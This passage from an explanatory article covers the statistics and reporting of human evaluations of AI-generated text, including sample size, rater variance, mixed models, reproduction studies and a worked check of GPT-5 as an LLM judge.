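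The hospital has to decide how large a lead would change its choice. If A costs more, managers might require it to be at least 0.4 points clearer, and in that case 12 patients would be about right. If they would act on a lead of 0.2, the hospital would need about 50 patients and 200 questions.

With three raters, the 2.8 is far too low. The hospital has to use its own raters to estimate how much raters differ, and three give a very poor estimate, so the 95% interval has to extend nearly four standard errors each way instead of two. That is about 0.9 points on a scale with only four points between its ends, and the study would need a true lead of more than one point to reach 80% power.

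Small studies also exaggerate the differences they detect. If A's true lead is 0.1 and the standard error is 0.13, the measured lead usually has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, so a significant result in A's favour would overstate its lead almost threefold. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 and found warnings about low power and exaggerated effects among them.

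### Published comparisons are often too small

The best-known evidence comes from *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), in which Card, Henderson and colleagues examined 117 comparisons from 41 papers at EMNLP 2019, a leading conference on language technology. To find out what differences such studies could detect, they simulated experiments using variances estimated from several large sets of ratings. With variances typical of most of those datasets, the most common design, three raters and 100 texts, had too little power to reliably detect differences smaller than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

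The formula gives nearly the same answer. Converted to differences on a five-point scale, these variances correspond to standard deviations of about 0.44 for raters, 0.56 for texts and 1.5 for the residual. The standard error is 0.27, and 2.8 times that is 0.77. The hospital's first two figures are realistic, but its residual of 0.8 is optimistic. This makes little difference with 12 raters and 100 questions, because a residual of 1.5 would raise the standard error only from 0.13 to 0.14.

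Howcroft and Rieser (2021) argued in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* that the situation was even worse. Card and colleagues had used a significance test that is too lenient when raters are few, and their simulated raters judged every text, whereas Howcroft and Rieser's judged only 25 each. Howcroft and Rieser also found that real differences were small, at less than three-quarters of the distance between neighbouring points on the rating scale for nine of the 12 systems they could assess.

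With 100 texts and three ratings of each, a study needed an ordinal model to detect a difference of that size with 80% power, unless raters and texts varied little. An ordinary linear model treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, whereas an ordinal model estimates where raters separate one score from the next. In the simulations, an ordinal model with 50 texts was about as powerful as a linear one with 100. However, Howcroft and Rieser generated their data from an ordinal model, which gave ordinal models an advantage they may not have on real ratings.

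In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), Pandita, Welty and colleagues measured how results change when researchers ignore the fact that each rater judges many items. They used 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety. They repeatedly resampled this data to compare two simulated systems, one that matched the human ratings and one whose ratings they had partly scrambled. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the systems were equal) was 0.019 when they ignored raters' habits and 0.045 when they accounted for them.

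The effect was larger for social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20. On a measure of accuracy, the number of ratings needed for a significant result rose from 500 to 2,500, though the increase may not be exactly fivefold because the researchers tried only a few study sizes. The ratings concerned safety and toxicity rather than writing quality but, as in the hospital's case, the effect arises because each person carries their habits from one item to the next.

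Ranking several systems can take many more raters than comparing two. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of computer-generated speech in Indian languages, found that rankings of five to seven systems became stable with 100 to 200 raters. A ranking counted as stable if it correlated at 0.95 or more with the ranking from all the raters. The full ranking included the smaller group's own votes, which raises the correlation, so more raters may be needed.

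### Getting the variances from a pilot

No single sample size suits every evaluation. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated the same degree of scrambling in seven datasets. On one measure, the smallest sufficient number of ratings ranged from 200 to 10,000. The hospital therefore needs estimates from its own raters and questions. It could ask eight patients to score both systems' replies to 40 questions, then work out the variances as follows:

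1. It removes each patient's average and each question's average from the differences. What remains has a variance of 0.64, the residual variance.
2. The eight patients' average leads for A have a variance of 0.176. Residual noise explains 0.64/40, or 0.016, which leaves a rater variance of 0.16.
3. The 40 questions' average leads have a variance of 0.44. Residual noise explains 0.64/8, or 0.08, which leaves a text variance of 0.36.

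The hospital can now put any number of raters and questions into the formula. Educational testers call the pilot a G study and the projections D studies. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) made such projections from the writing of 30 people, which two human raters and seven AI raters had scored. Scores from only two human raters give very little information about how much human raters in general differ.

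With only eight patients, the pilot is compatible with a true standard deviation between raters of anywhere from 0.25 to 0.84, so the hospital should plan for more variation than it found. If the true figure is 0.6 instead of 0.4, 12 patients and 100 questions give a standard error of 0.18 instead of 0.13. The hospital should also not base its plans on the lead in the pilot. That lead has a standard error of 0.18, so a lead of 0.4 in the pilot could easily be 0.1 in reality.

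If raters differ a lot because the brief is unclear, improving the brief may cost less than adding raters. Choosing questions that are more alike also reduces the variance, but if the hospital tests only questions about fasting, its result will apply only to fasting.

### Dividing the questions among raters

Not everyone has to judge everything. The hospital can collect 300 comparisons in several ways, with very different precision:

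| Who judges what | Questions in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 patients judge the same 100 questions | 100 | 0.24 |
| 12 patients judge the same 25 questions | 25 | 0.17 |
| 4 groups of 3 patients, each group with its own 25 questions | 100 | 0.14 |
| 12 patients, each with their own 25 questions | 300 | 0.13 |

The last design is the most precise, but no two patients see the same question, so the hospital can't check whether they agree. Using groups of three is almost as precise and gives the hospital three opinions on every question. The hospital should assign both patients and questions to the groups at random. If the oldest patients got all the questions about medicines, the hospital couldn't tell whether a low score was due to the patients or the topic.

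Every patient should also judge both systems equally often, or differences in harshness won't cancel out. Suppose patients' harshness has a standard deviation of 0.5, and six patients score only A while six others score only B. The standard error is then 0.31, compared with 0.12 if all 12 score both.

Sometimes a patient can't fairly judge both replies to a question. For example, a patient who has learned from A's reply when to stop eating can't show whether B's reply would have taught her the same thing. Half the patients can instead read A's replies to questions 1 to 50 and B's replies to questions 51 to 100, while the other half do the reverse. Each patient still judges both systems, and both systems are still judged on every question.

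### Analysing the ratings

The simplest sound analysis averages each patient's differences and treats the 12 averages as the data. If the patients all judged the same questions, this analysis accounts for variation between patients but not between questions, so the result holds only for the questions in the study.

A mixed-effects model allows for both. It estimates A's average lead along with how much that lead varies between patients and between questions, and it uses all of this to calculate the margin of error. For the statistics program R, Howcroft and Rieser write the model as

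rating ~ system + (system | participant) + (system | item)

The two bracketed terms let A's lead differ between participants and between items. Analysts often shorten these to (1 | participant) and (1 | item), which allows some patients to be harsher and some questions to be harder but assumes that everyone favours A by the same amount on every question. With three raters and 100 questions, the shorter terms would again give the misleading standard error of about 0.06.

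Clustered standard errors correct the margin of error around A's lead without changing the estimate of the lead itself. The software adds up each patient's deviations from the average, then measures how widely those totals vary. If all 25 of a patient's comparisons lean towards A, they count as one patient with a strong preference, not as 25 independent comparisons. Chakrabarty and colleagues clustered their comparisons of human and AI fiction by reader, using a version of the method designed for small numbers of clusters. Clustering by reader doesn't account for several readers judging the same passage, so an evaluator who wants to generalise to new passages has to cluster by passage as well.

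Both methods become unreliable with few raters. *Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible* (2017) cites simulations in which a mixed model for yes-or-no outcomes needed at least 50 clusters (here, raters) with 50 observations each, even in a very simple design. With three raters, 20 questions and the hospital's variances, a mixed model would estimate zero variance between raters about 15% of the time, and its margin would then be far too small. Ordinary clustered standard errors also tend to be too small with few clusters. With only a handful of raters, the hospital should show each one's average lead and limit its claim to that panel.

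### What a fixed budget buys

Expert raters cost more per judgement, and more per person because the hospital has to test and train each one. Suppose a clinician costs $600 to test and train, plus $20 per comparison, and a patient costs $20 to recruit, plus $2 per comparison. Clinicians' scores vary as before. Patients' scores vary more, with standard deviations of 0.6 for raters, 0.6 for texts and 1.2 for the residual. The hospital has $12,000 to compare the systems' relevance.

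| Plan | Standard error for clinicians' view | Standard error for patients' view |
|---|---|---|
| 3 clinicians judge the same 170 questions | 0.24 | none |
| 12 clinicians in groups of 3, 20 questions per group | 0.14 | none |
| 200 patients, 10 for each of 400 questions | none | 0.06 |
| 100 patients, 5 for each of 400 questions, and 6 clinicians in groups of 3, 20 random questions per group | 0.20 | 0.07 |

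Three clinicians are a poor choice, even though they make more than twice as many comparisons as the 12 clinicians do. The 200 patients give the most precise figure, but only for the patients' own view, and recruiting more of them wouldn't correct any volunteer bias. The mixed plan is the best of the four if the hospital needs both views, and the 12 clinicians are best if it needs only the clinicians' view.

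In the mixed plan, the patients' ratings can also improve the clinicians' estimate. If patients put A ahead by 0.4 on all 400 questions but by 0.5 on the 40 that clinicians judged, those 40 probably suit A unusually well. The hospital can adjust for this:

estimated clinicians' lead = patients' lead on all questions + (clinicians' lead − patients' lead on the shared questions)

If clinicians put A ahead by 0.2 on the shared questions, the estimate for all 400 is 0.4 + (0.2 − 0.5), or 0.1. The same idea is used to correct LLM judges with human ratings, and Unell and colleagues describe one form of this correction as prediction-powered inference. The 40 questions must be a random sample, because if clinicians chose the ones that looked dangerous, the correction would fit only dangerous questions.

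The adjustment has limited value here. If the two groups' scores vary equally from question to question, it reduces the error only when the correlation between them is above 0.5. It also doesn't make the six clinicians more representative of the profession, and differences between clinicians alone would give a standard error of 0.16 (0.4/√6), compared with the total of 0.20.

Correctness needs a separate calculation because dangerous errors are rare. The number of questions then matters more than the number of raters, if the clinicians are good at finding errors and each checks drafts from both systems. If 4% of A's drafts and 1% of B's contain a dangerous error, the hospital needs about 420 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming the two systems' errors are unrelated. The same $12,000 would pay for six clinicians to check 70 questions each. If they find only 80%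 of the errors, the hospital needs about 530 questions.

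## What to report, and how to judge a finished evaluation

The hospital now has to describe its evaluation so that people who took no part in it can decide whether to believe the result. A manager who reads "patients found A clearer" will want to know which patients, how the hospital recruited them and what it asked them. Published studies often leave out these details.

### What published studies leave out

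To measure how much is missing, Mei and colleagues started with 9,172 papers from the leading computational linguistics conferences. They used language models to find papers in which people had evaluated medium- or long-form text, then drew a sample from 2024 and 2025. Five of the researchers checked 284 of these papers by hand for 20 items that readers need to interpret or repeat a human evaluation. Not every item applies to every study, but the team expected most papers to report 15 or 16.

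The typical paper reported seven, and only five papers reported more than 13.

| Item | Papers that reported it |
|---|---|
| Criteria that raters judged | 98% |
| Number of texts | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Anything about the raters' background | 71% |
| Instructions to the raters | 52% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Where the raters came from | 35% |
| Steps to ensure careful rating | 22% |
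| Limitations of the human evaluation | 18% |
| A standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | under 10% |
| A power analysis | 0% |

Among papers that gave the numbers, the medians were three raters and 170 texts, and three raters are too few to generalize to other people. Of the papers that described their raters, 50% used experts, 31% students and 13% the papers' own authors. Mei and colleagues took the label "expert" from the papers and did not check what it meant.

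The coders gave credit for any information about an item, however vague. A paper could therefore report 15 items and still describe a poor study, while a careful team might leave out details for lack of space. The coders also disagreed fairly often. In a test on only five papers, three of them matched the two lead researchers' verdicts on yes-or-no items 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. Errors at that rate could shift some of the percentages in the table, but they can't explain the main result. If a paper reported 15 of the 20 items and a coder misjudged 19% of all 20 at random, the coder would still record about 13 as reported.

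### When human ratings vouch for an LLM judge

A flaw in human ratings can do more harm when researchers use the ratings to validate an LLM judge than when they use them to choose between two systems, because it can affect every text the judge later scores instead of a single choice. For example, if three student raters overrate long answers, their ratings will make a judge with the same bias look trustworthy, and that judge may go on to score 100,000 answers.

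Half of the 284 papers used an LLM judge, and a fifth of those used it for criteria that no person rated. To look for trends, Mei and colleagues had a language model code the rest of the papers. At EMNLP, the share of papers in which people and an LLM judged the same criteria was 4% in 2023, 30% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. They call this a rise, although the share fell in 2025, and the model's labels for this item matched the human coders' only 76% of the time.

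The decline in human evaluation is clearer. At ACL, the second-largest of these conferences in 2025, the share of papers on long-form text that included human evaluation fell from 66% in 2023 to 44% in 2025. More therefore depends on the remaining human ratings, but Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting among papers that used human ratings to check a judge.

### What happened when others repeated the ratings

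A good test of a report is whether another team can use it to repeat the evaluation. ReproHum, a project in which research groups repeat published evaluations, had trouble finding suitable ones. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) reports that only 13% of the papers considered had low enough barriers to repetition and enough information, including what the team could obtain by asking. All but one of the experiments the team then selected turned out to have flaws. Elangovan and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 5% of human evaluations are repeatable.

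In 2025, research groups ran a fifth yearly round of reproductions of human evaluations. The studies they manage to repeat are probably better documented than most, but repeating even these can cause problems.

In *With a Little Help from the Authors*, Plátek, Lango and Dušek (2023) repeated a test of a program that highlights places where a translation has omitted or added something. Two annotators judged whether the highlighted passages were mistranslated. The original researchers had published their code and instructions, but the annotation software no longer ran, and the new team could continue only because the original researchers had kept a working copy. The new team also found a bug in the analysis script, which kept only the last highlighted passage when a sentence had several and so removed just under 4% of the data.

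In the original study, 36.3% of the passages the program highlighted as omissions were real omissions. The new annotators put the figure at 14.2%, far below the original 95% interval of 33% to 40%. The main conclusion still held, because both pairs of annotators found the program much worse at detecting additions (2.3% and 2.0%).

Most of the fall comes from borderline cases where the missing words were trivial or easy to infer. The original annotators called 107 such translations wrong, while the new ones did so only seven times and more often accepted the translation. If only omissions of important information counted, the two figures would be 18.7% and 13.1%. Agreement within each pair did not reveal this difference, since kappa was 0.53 in the original study and 0.60 in the repeat. Each pair evidently had its own view of what counts as an omission.

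Loakman and Lin (2024) had fewer problems in *ReproHum #0087-01*. They repeated a study in which three colleagues of the authors ranked explanations of 40 fact-checks by how well they covered the important points. A person had written one explanation for each fact-check, and two models had produced the others. Loakman and Lin used three doctoral students as raters. Agreement was low in both studies (alpha was 0.26 in the original and 0.35 in the repeat), but all six raters ranked the same model above the other on average, though one only barely did. If the models were equally good and the raters independent, all six would favour the same one only about 3% of the time.

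The repeat is some evidence that the first three raters were not just favouring their colleagues. But all six raters had experience with fact-checking research, and both panels judged the same 40 items, so the result may not hold for ordinary readers or other claims. In both reproductions, the order of the systems or error types changed less than the individual figures, which suggests that a ranking such as "A beats B" is more trustworthy than a figure such as "36% of passages contain an error".

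### A standard form, and who checks it

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) introduced HEDS, a standard form for recording these details, and version 3.0 followed in 2025. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists some of the original form's questions, such as how researchers select the texts, what training raters receive, what raters see on the screen and how researchers process the raters' answers. Researchers can fill in most of the form before the study begins. If the hospital does this, it will notice gaps in its plan while it can still fix them, and will find it harder to change the analysis after seeing which system is ahead. Each form covers one experimental design, so the hospital needs one for its clinicians and another for its patients.

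Mei and colleagues object that authors complete such checklists themselves and reviewers rarely verify the answers. A checklist completed truthfully can also miss the real problem. Dhar and colleagues identified 22 recurring concerns about evaluation and found that many are missing from the checklists research institutions use.

Mei and colleagues' own paper shows how easily a checklist can miss errors. Its model paragraph for reporting an evaluation gives the coders' agreement on yes-or-no items as 73% with a kappa of 0.54, but the methods section gives 81% and 0.51. An appendix lists standard errors of about 0.001 for shares near one half, when a sample of 284 papers implies about 0.03. Neither error changes the conclusions, but someone using a checklist would note only that the paper reports agreement and standard errors.

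No one can check the figures without the underlying material. Plátek and colleagues found the bug because the original researchers had released their script. The hospital can likewise publish its brief, its analysis and the ratings with patients' names removed, and ask someone outside the project to recalculate the main result.

The report itself can be short. For the patients' ratings of clarity, the hospital might write:

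> We invited 400 patients, drawn at random from everyone who sent a question through the portal last year, and 240 (60%) took part. Their median age was 54, compared with 63 among those who did not. Each patient compared five pairs of drafts by A and B in random order, without knowing which system wrote which, and chose the clearer one. We drew the 400 questions at random from last year's file, and three patients judged each. Patients chose A's draft in 54% of the 1,200 comparisons (95% interval 50% to 58%, allowing for differences between patients and between questions). Weighting by age gives 53%. We planned the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a true share of 56%. We did not test whether patients understood the replies correctly. The instructions, anonymous ratings and analysis are in the appendix.

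This shows that the hospital has no clear winner on clarity and knows least about older patients.

### Questions to ask of a study

Readers can judge another team's evaluation by working through the questions below in order, because good answers to later questions can't make up for a bad answer to an earlier one.

| Question | Claim that a bad answer weakens |
|---|---|
| 1. Do the raters and texts resemble the people and texts in the conclusion? | "Patients prefer A" |
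| 2. Could these raters notice the faults that matter? | "A's drafts are correct" |
| 3. Why did they take part, and did they have a stake in the result? | "Other people would say the same" |
| 4. What did the brief tell them, especially about borderline cases? | "Only 5% of drafts contain an error" |
| 5. Could they tell which system wrote a text, and was the order random? | "The text made the difference" |
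| 6. Does the margin of error allow for the number of raters and the number of texts? | "The difference is real" |
| 7. What shows that they read carefully and judged for themselves? | "People judged the quality" |
| 8. What did the researchers do with disagreements and excluded ratings? | "The raters found that A is better" |
| 9. Can an outsider recalculate the result? | "The figures are right" |

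If the study doesn't answer a question, the claim beside it is unsupported, though not necessarily false. The reader can ask the authors for the missing information, but ReproHum's experience suggests that some won't reply. Often the study still supports a narrower claim, such as one about the panel itself.

### The questions applied to one study

Morabito and colleagues checked GPT-5's scores in their experiment on expectations by having people rate 54 submissions from each of the three tasks (images, job messages and acronyms). They concluded that GPT-5's scores agreed with the raters' scores about as closely as the raters' scores agreed with one another.

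The raters were five volunteers from the researchers' own lab, ranging from undergraduates to faculty, with three assigned to each task. Their background hardly matters for the images, since anyone with normal sight can tell how closely a picture resembles a target. But a recruiter would be a better judge of whether a job message is persuasive, and members of a university lab may not share the public's sense of humour. The sample of submissions is sound, because the researchers drew it in proportion from the full set.

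The volunteers knew the project's general aims and may have hoped that its judge would do well. But they would have found it hard to help the judge, because they had not seen GPT-5's scores and didn't know which model had helped with a submission or what the user had read about that model.

The raters and the GPT-5 judge used the same scoring guide, but the raters saw only the message and GPT-5 also received the job advertisement. GPT-5 could therefore detect when a message repeated the advertisement's phrases or ignored its requirements. This difference may explain some of the disagreement on this task.

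The main weakness is in the comparison itself. The figure for the human raters is the average correlation between two individuals, whereas the figure for GPT-5 is its correlation with the average of three. An average contains less random error than one person's scores, so it is easier to agree with. If any two raters correlate at r, then a fourth rater of the same kind should correlate with the average of the three at about

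r × √3 / √(1 + 2r)

| Task | Two raters | GPT-5 and the average of three raters | Expected for a fourth rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching an image | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Writing a job message | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Inventing funny acronyms | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

GPT-5 and another lab member had equal averages of 0.30, but GPT-5 did at least as well as the lab member on images and only about half as well on the two writing tasks. Morabito and colleagues also argue that a judge can't be expected to agree with raters more than they agree among themselves, but GPT-5 did so on the images.

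The writing results are too imprecise to show that GPT-5 is a poor judge, though. With 54 messages, the 95% interval around 0.17 runs from about −0.1 to 0.42, so GPT-5 may be as good as a fourth rater or no better than chance. Morabito and colleagues based the sample size on a pilot and a power analysis, which none of the 284 papers Mei and colleagues examined had done, but 54 messages are still too few to show how good the judge is on a single task.

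GPT-5 might also favour its own family of models. It scored work done with GPT models 0.33 points higher than the raters did, and work done with Claude models 0.15 points higher. The difference of 0.18 could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but these scores alone are not enough to compare the two families.

The check therefore supports using GPT-5 to score the images but leaves its scores for writing in doubt. Readers can tell this only because the appendix covers at least a dozen of Mei and colleagues' 20 items. The same paper describes a check of another program, which sorted participants' messages into collaborative and directive ones. Three people labelled 100 messages for that check, but the paper doesn't say who they were, so readers can't judge their skill or their stake in the result.

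More ratings would have made the check of GPT-5 much more informative. The experiment produced 162 job messages, and a rater needed one to two minutes for each. Rating the 108 unrated messages would have taken each volunteer two to four hours. It would have reduced the margin around the correlation from about 0.26 to 0.15, enough to distinguish a judge with a correlation of 0.17 from a fourth rater with one of 0.39.
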